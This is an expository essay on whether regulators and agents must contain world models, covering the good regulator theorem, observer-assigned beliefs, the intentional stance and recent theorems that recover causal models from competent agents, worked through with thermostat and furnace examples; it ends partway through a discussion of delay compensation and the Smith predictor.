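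They should also change as a careful person's beliefs would. Someone who knows that the room is at 17 or 18 °C and that the furnace is on can work out that it will next be at 18 or 19 °C. A middle reading then settles that it is at 18 °C. In general, someone who starts with the possibilities B, takes action a and receives reading s should be left with

update(B, a, s) = {y′ : some y in B would lead to y′ and s under action a}

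Virgo and colleagues require the belief in the controller's next state to include everything in this set. It can include more, which they describe as forgetting, but it can't exclude a possibility that the reasoning leaves open. The thermostat passes:

| Belief before | Furnace | Reading | What follows | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 or 18 °C | on | middle | 18 °C | 17 or 18 °C |
| 17 or 18 °C | on | high | 19 °C | 18 or 19 °C |
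| 18 or 19 °C | off | middle | 18 °C | 18 or 19 °C |
| 18 or 19 °C | off | low | 17 °C | 17 or 18 °C |

A device with two states loses information at every step because it cannot record which of three temperatures the room has reached.

The beliefs update consistently if and only if the system can't leave R. Suppose one step leads from a pair (x, y) in R to (x′, y′). If the system can't leave R, then (x′, y′) is also in R, so y′ is among the possibilities in ψ(x′). Consistency requires the same thing, since ψ(x′) must contain every y′ that fits the reading and could follow from a possibility in ψ(x). The only difference is that the first condition checks pairs one at a time, while the second groups them by internal state and reading.

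The match also holds when the system can leave R. Suppose an observer adds the pair (on, 19 °C) to R. That pair leads to (off, 20 °C), which is outside R. The belief for "on" becomes 17, 18 or 19 °C, so after a step of heating and a high reading, the room could be at 19 or 20 °C. But the belief for "off" is still 18 or 19 °C, which wrongly excludes 20 °C.

The observer uses the good set G to assign goals in the same way. In each internal state, the controller's goal is for the environment to be in one of the states that appear with that internal state in G. Because R lies inside G, the controller's beliefs always imply that its goal is met. The full theorem is that, for a given G and R, a controller is a good regulator if and only if it is one from its own point of view, as the observer describes that point of view.

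### A doorstop and a detective

The beliefs are the regulating set, grouped by internal state. This is why the proof is short and the theorem needs so few assumptions, but it also means that the beliefs add nothing to the fact that the controller regulates.

Virgo and colleagues illustrate this with a doorstop. It has one internal state, so it has one belief, that the door and its surroundings are somewhere in the regulating set, which never changes and never needs to. A detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects also has a model by this definition, but the detective's beliefs depend on what each clue reveals. The thermostat is much closer to the doorstop. Virgo and colleagues attribute the difference to how "intertwined" a system is with its environment, but they don't yet have a way to measure this.

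The observer chooses where the controller ends and its environment begins, what the controller is trying to do, and which regulating set to use. If the good set runs from 16 to 20 °C, for example, the same four pairs are still a regulating set, and so is a larger set in which the thermostat may be on at 16 to 19 °C and off at 17 to 20 °C. One observer can therefore say that "on" means 17 or 18 °C while another says that it means anything from 16 to 19 °C, and both descriptions are consistent.

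These choices don't make the model arbitrary. If someone reverses the thermostat's wiring, so that a low reading turns the heating off and a high reading turns it on, the room leaves the range from 17 to 19 °C wherever it starts. No choice of beliefs can then make the device a good regulator for that range.

Virgo and colleagues' theorem improves on Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem by covering regulators that are needlessly complicated and those that can't observe the whole environment. It also accounts for the apparent counterexamples, because a light-seeking vehicle can have a trivial or nearly trivial model. But it doesn't support Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should begin by building a model, and Virgo and colleagues explicitly decline to draw that conclusion.

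This view weakens Bach's argument more. His controller uses a forward model to compare possible actions, whereas the thermostat's forward model is in the observer's description. The update rule uses the fact that a lit furnace warms the room by 1 degree, but the observer supplies this fact. The rule uses it only at 17 and 18 °C, the temperatures that appear with "on", so the same beliefs would be consistent in a house where lighting the furnace at 19 °C made the room colder. And if the thermostat regulates both a cottage and a castle, the theorem implies that it has a model of each, although the device is internally the same in both.

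The theorem also applies only to systems without randomness, and Virgo and colleagues say that the extension to random ones isn't obvious. In a random system, requiring that the state never leave the good set would be very strict. For example, if a gust could occasionally cool the room to 16 °C from any state, a thermostat that kept the room between 17 and 19 °C nearly all the time would have no regulating set.

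### Beliefs from the internal model principle

The same four researchers had already connected beliefs with the internal model principle. Baltieri and colleagues start from a controller that is a model in the structural sense, meaning its states follow a simplified version of another system's states. They then reverse the simplification to obtain beliefs.

The day in the earlier heating example has six four-hour steps. A counter that records only whether the current step is odd or even is a simplified model of that day, because "odd" always changes to "even" when the day moves on. Reversing the simplification gives the beliefs attributed to the counter. "Odd" means that the day is at step 1, 3 or 5, and "even" means that it is at step 2, 4 or 6. Baltieri and colleagues prove that beliefs obtained this way always update consistently, provided that the day's dynamics are also made less precise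 in the attributed model. From step 1, that model allows the day to move to step 2, 4 or 6, because the counter doesn't distinguish between them.

This is a very limited form of Bayesian reasoning. It uses possibilities instead of probabilities, and it ignores observations, because the counter would change in the same way whatever a sensor read. The counter's beliefs also never overlap, since each step of the day corresponds to exactly one state of the counter. The thermostat's beliefs depend on its readings, and they overlap because both include 18 °C. Baltieri and colleagues therefore regard the Bayesian notion of a model as the more general one. A controller that is a model in the control-theory sense also has one in the observer's sense, but the thermostat has a model only in the observer's sense.

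Their version also changes what the model is about. Under the more defensible assumptions, the controller models the whole closed loop of environment, plant and controller. It models the environment alone only under the further assumption that the environment's state determines the rest of the loop.

### Shared information

Ruffini defines a model by the information that a regulator and its world have in common, so his definition doesn't require anyone to assign beliefs. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. He treats the world W and the regulator R as programs too, and measures what they share by

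M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R)

If it takes 100 bits to describe the world, 60 to describe the regulator and 130 to describe both together, the information they share, M, is 30 bits. On this definition, the regulator contains a model of the world whenever M is above zero, apart from small correction terms.

Ruffini measures regulation by compression. A room that stays near 18 °C produces a more repetitive temperature record than an unheated one, so a shorter program can print it. The gap Δ is the value of K for the record with the regulator off, minus its value for the record with the regulator on. His main bound concerns the probability of a particular world and regulator given the record x that they produced:

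P(W, R | x) ≤ C × 2^(M(W:R) − Δ)

C is a constant, and the probabilities come from a prior that halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. If the gap is 80 bits and the regulator and the world share 20 bits of information, the probability is at most C × 2⁻⁶⁰. Ruffini concludes that when the gap is large, they are exponentially unlikely to share little information.

Even if that is right, it makes a model likely but not necessary, since a regulator that shares nothing with its world can still succeed. The prior is also a convention about program length, and engineers and evolution may produce controllers at quite different frequencies from those it assigns.

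But the bound doesn't support the conclusion without another assumption. Ruffini notes that a sharper version has an extra factor of 2^(−K(R)), which he drops. A regulator can't share more information than it contains, so M is at most about K(R), and sharing can do no more than cancel the cost of the regulator's own length. Suppose the world takes 100 bits to describe, its record takes 100 bits with the regulator off, and the record takes 20 bits with it on. Ignoring constants, the weights of three possible regulators are as follows:

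| Regulator | Length | Bits shared | Joint length | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, shares nothing | 5 | 0 | 105 | 2⁻⁸⁵ |
| Long, shares everything | 60 | 60 | 100 | 2⁻⁸⁰ |
| Long, shares nothing | 60 | 0 | 160 | 2⁻¹⁴⁰ |

The long regulator that shares everything is far more probable than the other long one, but only 32 (2⁵) times as probable as the short one that shares nothing, even though the gap is 80 bits. The short regulator could be a switch in a house whose heating system has a built-in stabiliser. A large gap is therefore strong evidence of shared information only when there is a separate reason to think that the regulator is complicated.

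Ruffini's measure of success shares a weakness with entropy. A heater stuck at full power may hold a room at a constant 30 °C, and its temperature record compresses better than that of a thermostat that cycles around 18 °C. Recording the deviation from the set point instead doesn't help, because a constant deviation of 12 degrees compresses about as well as a constant deviation of zero. No program can calculate K exactly, so Ruffini suggests estimating the gap with an ordinary compression program.

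### Dennett's intentional stance

The idea that an observer can treat a device as having beliefs comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), a forum post that quotes him at length, describes three ways of predicting what a system will do. An observer taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics, and one taking the design stance assumes that the system will work as its designer intended. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

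Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour. He is willing to credit a thermostat with about half a dozen beliefs and desires, such as the belief that the room is too cold. These have very little content, because the same mechanism could control the water in a tank if it were attached to different equipment. A device with many sensors and ways of acting is harder to reuse for another job without rebuilding it, so its states are more specifically about its surroundings. Dennett sees "no magic moment" in the progression from thermostats to real believers. But he thinks the patterns in behaviour that the intentional stance picks out are objective. Martians who could predict people's every movement from physics, without treating them as believers, would be missing something real.

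However, a test based on behaviour alone can fail to exclude anything. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) describe a system only by its outputs in response to inputs, and ask whether it would be the best possible system for some imagined environment with some goal. Every system passes, though sometimes only trivially. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves that any system that doesn't act at random is the uniquely best one for at least one such environment. The construction works for a wristwatch as well as a thermostat. For the thermostat, the observer says that it "believes" it will lose all chance of success if it ever departs from its switching rule.

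An observer also cannot work out an agent's beliefs separately from its goals. McGregor and colleagues imagine an agent whose goal is to succeed at least once. With probability 0.9, it has already succeeded without knowing it and is in a place where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise, it is in a place where only action B would bring its first. It should choose B, because its choice matters only if it hasn't yet succeeded. An observer who thought it wanted as many successes as possible would wrongly infer that it believed it was probably in the place where only B brings success.

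McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to say which readings are better or more natural. Dennett would prefer the reading that predicts best with the least effort, but which reading does so depends on the situations in which it is tested. Rohin Shah, who writes about AI safety, objects in a comment on the forum post that success in familiar situations doesn't show that the stance will work in new ones. For example, "it wants the room warm" predicts a thermostat's behaviour well until someone replaces the heater with an air conditioner.

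### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but by this test it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

The main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it goes right, and 0.3 if it goes left. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, going left becomes the better choice. A mouse that learns about the change and switches to left passes the test.

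A further experiment distinguishes what an agent wants from the means it uses to get it. If the experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to changes in the ice. So the mouse cares about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat by supposing that its heater starts to cool the room. An existing thermostat would keep its old rule, so it isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, perhaps with the switch reversed, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Likewise, reinforcement learning would produce a different policy if actions had different effects, but a finished policy that can no longer learn generally wouldn't change.

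This account locates the causal knowledge better than the observer's reading does, because the designer's choice of wiring depends on what the heater does, while the installed thermostat's rule doesn't. The account also gives a reason to doubt that an agent needs a rich model. Suppose an engineer adds a rule that reverses the switch whenever ten minutes of heating leave the room colder. The thermostat would then adapt to a heater that cools and pass this version of the test, using only one stored bit to record which way the heater works. It would still fail if the heater worked normally by day and in reverse by night, because a setting based on ten minutes of evidence from the afternoon would be wrong after dark.

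The test still depends partly on the observer, who must decide whether to include the designer and which variables to measure. For example, if the experimenters leave out the residents' comfort, the procedure will identify the room's temperature as the designer's goal, although it is only a means to comfort. The proof that the procedure finds the right agents and goals also assumes that every agent learns about each change and responds to it in the best possible way. But once the observer has chosen the variables, an experiment determines whether the system adapts, and the ordinary thermostat fails however the observer interprets it.

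## Proofs that competence across many tasks requires a model

A thermostat needs only one stored bit to adapt to a heater that starts to cool the room. It would need to store more if it also had to cope with a blocked flue, a jammed window, new residents and every combination of these. Several recent theorems build on the idea that a system needs a model to be competent across many tasks, but not simply to regulate something. The proofs all show that someone who could see a competent agent's choices across enough tasks could calculate how its environment works, so the choices must contain that information.

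### Adapting to many changes

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that observes part of its environment, makes one decision and receives a score. The environment is a causal Bayesian network, a graph with arrows from causes to effects and, for each variable, the probabilities of its values given its direct causes. Someone intervenes on the environment, and the agent, which knows what the intervention is, has to choose well under the new conditions. An intervention may fix a variable, shift it by a set amount or swap its values, as long as the change doesn't depend on the other variables. It may also be a random choice among several such interventions.

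Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent chooses optimally under every such mixture, its choices determine the graph and the probabilities for all the variables that influence its score. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible score, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the weakest causal links may be missing from the graph. They also prove conversely that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good choices.

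The proof finds the mixture of interventions at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a window is open, and in warm weather it is open 70 per cent of the time. A random device makes the weather warm with probability q and otherwise shuts the window. The window is then open with probability 0.7q, so the agent should guess "open" only if q is above 5/7. An observer who knows nothing about the window, but sees the guess change at 5/7, can divide 0.5 by 5/7 to get 0.7, the probability that the window is open in warm weather.

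The observer then repeats the procedure for cold weather, when the window is open 10 per cent of the time. The best guess is now "shut", so the random device has to mix in an intervention that opens the window, and the guess changes when 0.9q is one half. From this the observer recovers a probability of 0.9 that the window is shut. Since changing the weather changed the probability, the weather must affect the window.

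This works for almost all environments. It fails, for example, when a variable affects only how widely another one varies and the agent's average score doesn't depend on that spread, because the agent's choices then don't reveal the connection. Richens and Everitt must also assume that the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities. Otherwise an agent could succeed everywhere by always taking the same action, like the putter on Thobani's sloping green.

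They tested the recovery on 1,000 randomly generated environments and measured how the errors in the graph and the probabilities varied with the agent's regret, which is how far its score falls short of the best possible. Each environment had just one yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, so only three graphs were possible: the first variable causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither causes the other.

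A more serious limit for the question about controllers is that the theorems assume the agent's decision doesn't affect anything in the environment that influences its score. This holds for guessing about a window, and for classification and forecasting generally, but not for a thermostat. Richens and Everitt say that their theorems don't cover Markov decision processes, the standard description of an agent whose actions change the state it faces next.

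### When the decision changes the environment

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this assumption. "Mediation" means that a decision affects the score through the environment. A workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), gives the example of a controller that runs a garden sprinkler. The month is an input to the controller and affects the chance of rain. Rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the grass is wet, and the controller gets a reward for wet grass and a penalty for using water. An observer who knows the best decision under every intervention can recover the link between month and rain by the same method as in the window example. The probabilities in the window example come from another example in the workshop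 paper.

However, the observer must already know the list of variables, the exact reward function, which variables the decision affects directly, and with what probabilities. For the sprinkler, this means knowing how likely the grass is to be wet with the water on and with it off. Bach thinks a controller has to learn this kind of fact. The proof is compatible with the controller knowing it, but doesn't show that an observer could work it out from the controller's choices.

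Ceriscioli and Mohan partly solve this problem for multi-step processes. They treat the previous action as one more variable in the environment, so the observer needs to know only the immediate effects of the present action. If lighting the furnace warms the room a minute later, the observer can recover that effect. The reward must still depend directly on the action, as it does when using fuel carries a penalty.

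The result also requires optimal choices, although Ceriscioli and Mohan say they are working on an approximate version. Its simplest form requires an environment whose rules don't change over time. Irrigation, for example, wets the soil in the dry season but makes almost no difference when the ground is already soaked, so an observer who studied two rainy days would conclude that irrigation has no effect. The calculation also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty yes-or-no variables have more than a million combinations of values, so the proof shows that the information exists but doesn't give a practical way to extract it from a large system.

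Ceriscioli and Mohan extend the argument to controllers, but only to extremely adaptable ones. A heating controller has to deal with cold spells, open windows and perhaps an ageing sensor, but it doesn't have to choose correctly under every mixture of every intervention on every variable. Its choices under a smaller set of conditions may be consistent with many causal models.

### Many goals in one environment

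Richens and colleagues keep the environment the same and vary the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action, and this dependence does not change over time. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "get to the kitchen eventually, then turn on the dishwasher at the next step", or a choice between several sequences. The goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

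The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate δ, which limits how far its chance of success can fall short of the best possible. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must achieve it at least 60 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that if this holds for every goal up to depth n, then the agent's policy determines each transition probability P with an error of at most

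√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with probability 0.7 and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.065 if the agent is optimal and 0.20 if its failure rate is 90 per cent. At depth 10,001, these limits fall to 0.0065 and 0.02. Even an agent that performs poorly on very long goals must therefore carry accurate information about its environment, provided it reliably performs at least that well.

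The agent needn't know about rare events, though. If P is 0.001, the error limit for an optimal agent at depth 101 is 0.0045, more than four times P, so the policy is compatible with the event never happening.

This approach avoids a difficulty with the intentional stance, which is that an observer can't work out an agent's beliefs separately from its goals, as McGregor and colleagues found. Here the observer gives the agent its goals. The agent also has to succeed in the real environment, whereas in McGregor and colleagues' set-up it only has to be the best system for some imagined environment. Richens and colleagues compare their result with planning, which uses a model and a goal to find a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a policy and a model to find the goal. Their procedure uses a policy and its goals to find the model.

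### Recovering a probability from bets

The proof uses goals that amount to bets. Suppose an old furnace lights on 70 per cent of attempts, and the agent will have to try it 10 times. Beforehand, the agent has to press one of two buttons. If it presses the left one, it achieves its goal if the furnace lights at most k times. If it presses the right one, it achieves its goal if the furnace lights more than k times. An optimal agent presses the button that is more likely to lead to success:

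| k | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at most k successes | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Chance of more than k successes | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Best bet | more | more | more | at most | at most |

The agent bets on "more than k" for every k from 0 to 6, and on "at most k" from 7 to 10. To turn these bets into an estimate, Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, counts the "more than k" bets, subtracts a half and divides by the number of tries:

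(7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65

An optimal agent would make the same 11 bets for any probability between about 0.645 and 0.741, so bets on 10 tries can't narrow the probability further. With 100 tries, the agent bets on "more than k" up to k = 69, and the estimate is (70 − 0.5)/100 = 0.695. The observer can calculate this from the agent's bets without watching the furnace.

Nayebi allows the agent to choose at random, and the observer then adds up its probabilities of betting on "more than k". He also replaces the limit on failure at every goal with a limit on average regret, where regret is the proportion by which the chance of success falls short of the best possible. Betting the wrong way at k = 6 gives a 35 per cent chance of success instead of 65, a regret of 46 per cent. But with 1,000 tries, the chances at k = 700 are about 51 and 49 per cent, so the wrong bet adds little regret. Low average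 regret therefore requires an agent to get the lopsided bets right, but not the nearly even ones.

His bound on the average error depends on where one draws the line between lopsided and nearly even. If a bet counts as lopsided when the chances are at least 75 to 25, the bound is

average error ≤ 1.73/√n + 1.5 × average regret

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Leaving out that last term gives these limits:

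| Average regret | 100 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.173 | 0.017 |
| 1 per cent | 0.188 | 0.032 |
| 5 per cent | 0.248 | 0.092 |

With 100 tries the guarantee is weak, even for a perfect agent. With 10,000 it is fairly strong, but extra tries don't reduce the part of the error that comes from regret. An agent with low average regret can still be badly wrong about a few transitions, no matter how many tries the bets involve.

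Richens and colleagues also ran an experiment that relaxed the assumption about failure. They trained agents on different amounts of random experience in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. Yet the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n. The method therefore seems to work for real agents that don't meet the strict assumption, at least in small environments.

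### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, but still limits the failure rate on every goal. That rate must now be below one half, because an agent that tossed a fair coin before every bet would succeed half the time, which is always at least half as good as the best policy, but its choices would contain no information.

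Cifuentes also finds simpler goals that work. An observer can ask the agent to choose between making the furnace light r times in a row and having it fail to light s times in a row. If the furnace has a 70 per cent chance of lighting, three successes in a row (probability 0.343) are a better bet than one failure (0.3), but four in a row (0.240) are a worse one. From these two choices alone, the observer can infer that the chance of lighting is between 0.68 and 0.72, a more precise estimate than the 11 bets on 10 tries give.

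Cifuentes extends the result to hidden states, proving that it holds even if the agent can't tell any of the states apart. Such an agent can do well by making its bet and then moving at random, because random movement will eventually bring it back to the right state as many times as necessary. It can achieve its goal without knowing that it has done so, because success depends on the real states and not on what the agent observes.

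As Cifuentes says, the agent reasons only at the first step, when it works out which bet is more likely to succeed. A penalty for taking too long could make the result false, because random movement would no longer be optimal. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere wouldn't need to know anything about the underlying world. Most controllers are closer to that case. A thermostat's task, for example, concerns the temperature at its sensor, and it isn't rewarded for events it can't detect.

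The oddity also shows how artificial the goals are. Few real tasks consist of trying an action thousands of times and being right about the total, with unlimited time between attempts. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of simple tasks would also be sufficient, but they leave identifying them to future work. The theorems show that some kinds of broad competence require a model, but it remains unclear how many everyday kinds do.

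### One-step goals

An agent can achieve goals that depend only on the next state without knowing the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that even a policy that is optimal for all such goals places no bounds on these probabilities beyond 0 and 1. If the goal is a warmer room one minute from now, the agent needs to know only that lighting the furnace is more likely to achieve it than leaving it off. It will make the same choice whether the chances are 90 and 10 per cent or 60 and 40.

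Similarly, the one-step thermostat's switching point doesn't reveal the heat loss or the furnace's power separately. The bets on 10 tries reveal more because they turn a probability into a number of successes, and varying k locates that number.

Competence at a single goal doesn't require a model either, however deep the goal is. The agent's answer to one bet, say at k = 6, shows only that the furnace's chance of lighting is above about 0.645. An agent that always faced that bet could press the right button every time without knowing anything about the furnace. So these theorems imply very little about a controller with one fixed set point. They could apply to a controller whose set points change, if we treat the set points as a family of goals.

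### Causal information in the policy

An agent's choice of action is an intervention on its environment, so the recovered probabilities are causal in Pearl's sense. This assumes, as Nayebi states explicitly, that the next state has the same probability whether the agent chooses the action or an outside intervention sets it. Under this assumption, low average regret on the bets implies that the agent approximately knows P(next state | state, do(action)).

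Competence across many tasks doesn't imply knowledge of counterfactuals. Suppose a house has two burners, each of which lights on 70 per cent of attempts. In one version of the house, damp air is the only thing that stops the burners, and it always stops both or neither. In another version, each burner has its own unrelated faults. If the first burner failed last night, would the second have lit? It would also have failed if damp air was the cause, but would have had a 70 per cent chance of lighting if the faults were unrelated. Trying either burner has the same effect in both versions, so an agent that tries one burner at a time would have no reason to choose differently. Nayebi proves that even perfect performance on the bets leaves such questions open, unless the environment is deterministic.

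Transition probabilities also leave out some causal relations within a state. Suppose the state records whether the window is open and whether there is a draught. The transition probabilities give the chance of each combination at the next step, but they can't generally show whether the open window causes the draught or the draught blows the window open. An agent can plan for any goal without knowing which, but it would need to know in order to adapt if someone nailed the window shut. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

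### Information and simulation

None of these proofs shows that an agent has a component that predicts the future. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem concerns information in the policy, and doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. Their claim elsewhere that there is "no model-free path to general agents" doesn't mean that a model-free learner couldn't become a general agent. If one did, the theorem implies that its finished policy would contain the information in a model. Zhu notes that "world model" has become an ambiguous term, partly because one can regard even a policy as implicitly containing one.

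An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With bets on 10 tries, each combination has 11 possible values of k, which makes 22,000 bets in all. An engineer could store the right answers in a list and build a device that looks up the answer to each bet, then moves at random until it has made the required attempts. The device would be optimal on all 22,000 bets, and an observer could recover an approximate model from it. But it would never predict anything, and it could not use the information in its list for a different kind of goal.

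The argument for a real internal model is that no such list could cover every goal. By Cifuentes's count, an environment with two states and two actions has about 2²⁵⁶ goals with two sub-goals. A physical device that did well on all of them would have to work out its answers from something much smaller, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. This seems a good argument, but it depends on a limit on storage, which the theorems don't assume. Their proofs need only the bets, which a list can supply. Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem had to assume a storage limit for the same reason.

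Richens and colleagues also point out that the method can miss what an agent knows. If an agent has an accurate model but plans badly, its choices would reveal little of that model. Researchers who look for models in a neural network's internal activity might still find it. If an agent plans almost perfectly using a mistaken model, the method recovers the mistaken model.

### When nobody announces the task

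In the theorems about new environments, the agent knows what has changed, but a thermostat usually isn't told that a window is open. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study an agent that must infer from experience which of several environments it is in. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state, a single policy that is close to optimal in both must have different memories in the two environments when it reaches that state.

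The agent chooses its action from its goal and its memory, which can include the present state. If its memories were the same in both environments, its actions would be too, and it would do badly in at least one of them. The strength of the conclusion depends on how often a good agent reaches the state, how soon, and how much it loses by choosing the wrong action. If the agent's shortfall is a tenth of the loss from always choosing wrongly there, its memories in the two environments must differ by at least 0.8, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap).

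Yamin and colleagues tested this in a small simulated maze. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent knows whether it should reach the upper or the lower end. In one version the controls work normally, and in the other "up" and "down" are reversed. Nothing in the corridor shows which version the agent is in, so it has to enter one arm, see which one it is, and turn back if necessary.

A memoryless agent succeeded in only 19 per cent of trials, although guessing would have succeeded in 50 per cent. Its training had rewarded opposite actions in the same situation, and it often dithered at the fork. An agent that could see its last few positions and actions succeeded 88 per cent of the time, and two agents with recurrent networks, which carry information forward from step to step, succeeded 75 and 78 per cent of the time. A memoryless agent that knew which version of the maze it was in always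 succeeded. A recurrent agent with the same knowledge succeeded only 78 per cent of the time, so at least some of the recurrent agents' failures probably came from training difficulties rather than from failing to identify the maze.

The agents' internal states changed as the theorem predicts. On the first visit to the fork, a simple classifier could not identify from an agent's internal state which version the agent was in. On later visits, the classifier was right 97 to 100 per cent of the time for the agents with memory and 50 per cent of the time for the agent without it.

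This is better evidence than the bets about what is inside an agent, but it can require very little memory. One bit is enough for the maze. Nayebi has a similar result for agents that can't see the whole state. Such an agent must remember the difference between two histories if it would otherwise make opposite bets, both lopsided, on the same event. He writes that no theorem can force an agent to make distinctions "that are never tested by the goals".

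An agent needs a more detailed memory to pass more demanding tests. Even-money bets on an event show only whether the agent should think it more likely than not. Nayebi therefore has the agent choose between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. If it prefers the event to a 65 per cent lottery but not to a 75 per cent one, its estimate of the event's probability is between 65 and 75 per cent. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05.

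Yamin and colleagues also prove that an observer can recover the local effects of actions from the agent's memory, but this requires a much stronger assumption. The memory must be enough to predict the value of every action for a range of extra goals, each of which scores the agent on its next state. Those values are averages over the possible next states, so an agent that can predict enough of them already has most of the information in a one-step model. In the maze, a decoder that used one recurrent agent's memory mispredicted the next position at the fork 17 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for always guessing the most common outcome. For the memoryless agent, the decoder did no better than guessing.

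An agent that already has a causal model can use it to identify an unannounced change. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) describes a delivery rover that moves from a mild city to somewhere with different friction and visibility. The planner assigns a probability to each combination of the rover's situation and the possible change, updates these probabilities after every observation, and chooses actions that take both into account. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that including uncertainty about the change preserves the mathematical structure that standard planning methods rely on. However, their planner starts with the causal model, so its success wouldn't show that a rover without one must fail.

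## Whether delay and long horizons require prediction

Most of these proofs don't apply to a controller with one task and one fixed set point. Bach thinks even such a controller needs a model, because its objective sums deviations over time and its actions may take a while to work. An example with a one-step delay is enough to test this, and is small enough to solve exactly.

### An action that takes effect a step late

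Suppose a room neither gains nor loses heat by itself, and any heating or cooling that the controller orders arrives one step late. If u(t) is the temperature change ordered at step t, the deviation follows

e(t + 1) = e(t) + u(t − 1) + noise

The noise represents random disturbances, which are zero to begin with. A purely reactive controller might issue a correction equal and opposite to the current deviation, u(t) = −e(t). Without the delay, this would bring the room to its set point in one step, but with it, a room that starts 1 degree too warm never settles. The first correction hasn't taken effect by step 1, so the controller issues the same correction again, and the second one takes effect when the deviation is already zero.

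The controller can avoid this by remembering its last order. Before any noise, the next deviation will be e(t) + u(t − 1), so it can cancel that instead:

u(t) = −(e(t) + u(t − 1))

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation, reactive rule | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Order, reactive rule | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Deviation, predictive rule | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
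| Order, predictive rule | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reactive rule repeats its six steps for ever, while the predictive rule settles at zero in two.

A gentler reactive rule, u(t) = −k e(t) with k below 1, does settle. If the noise has a variance of 1 at each step, the long-run variance of the deviation under this rule is

(1 + k) / (k(1 − k)(2 + k))

This is smallest when k is about 0.46, where it equals 2.39. The predictive rule leaves a variance of 2, which comes from the two most recent disturbances. No controller could have cancelled those, because a correction would have arrived too late. The advantage of prediction grows with the delay:

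| Delay in steps | Best reactive gain | Variance, reactive | Variance, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 2.39 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 3.89 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 5.40 | 4 |

For very long delays, the reactive controller's variance is about 1.53 times as large. So whether a delay calls for prediction depends on how much deviation is acceptable. A designer who can accept a variance of 2.5 with a one-step delay needs only a modest gain. *Structured H-infinity control of infinite dimensional systems* (2017) similarly says that delays are common in the process industry and can make standard controllers overreact, but that an engineer first has to decide whether the delay is large enough to matter.

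The predictive rule can also make control unstable if it assumes the wrong delay. If the heat takes two steps to arrive, a controller that allows for one will produce swings that grow by about a third at every step. The reactive rule with a gain of 0.46 stays stable in the same room, although its variance rises to 5.37. An error in the heater's strength does less harm. If the heater is half as strong as expected, the predictive rule still halves the deviation every two steps.

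### Is one remembered action a model?

Engineers have had a general method for dealing with delays since the late 1950s, when Otto Smith introduced the Smith predictor. It simulates how the plant would behave without the delay. The controller receives the simulated output, corrected by the difference between the real output and a delayed copy of the simulated output. According to *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay* (2022), the predictor contains a model of both the plant and the delay, which lets the designer choose the rest of the controller as if there were no delay.

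For the room, the simulation is m(t + 1) = m(t) + u(t), and the controller receives

e(t) + m(t) − m(t − 1)

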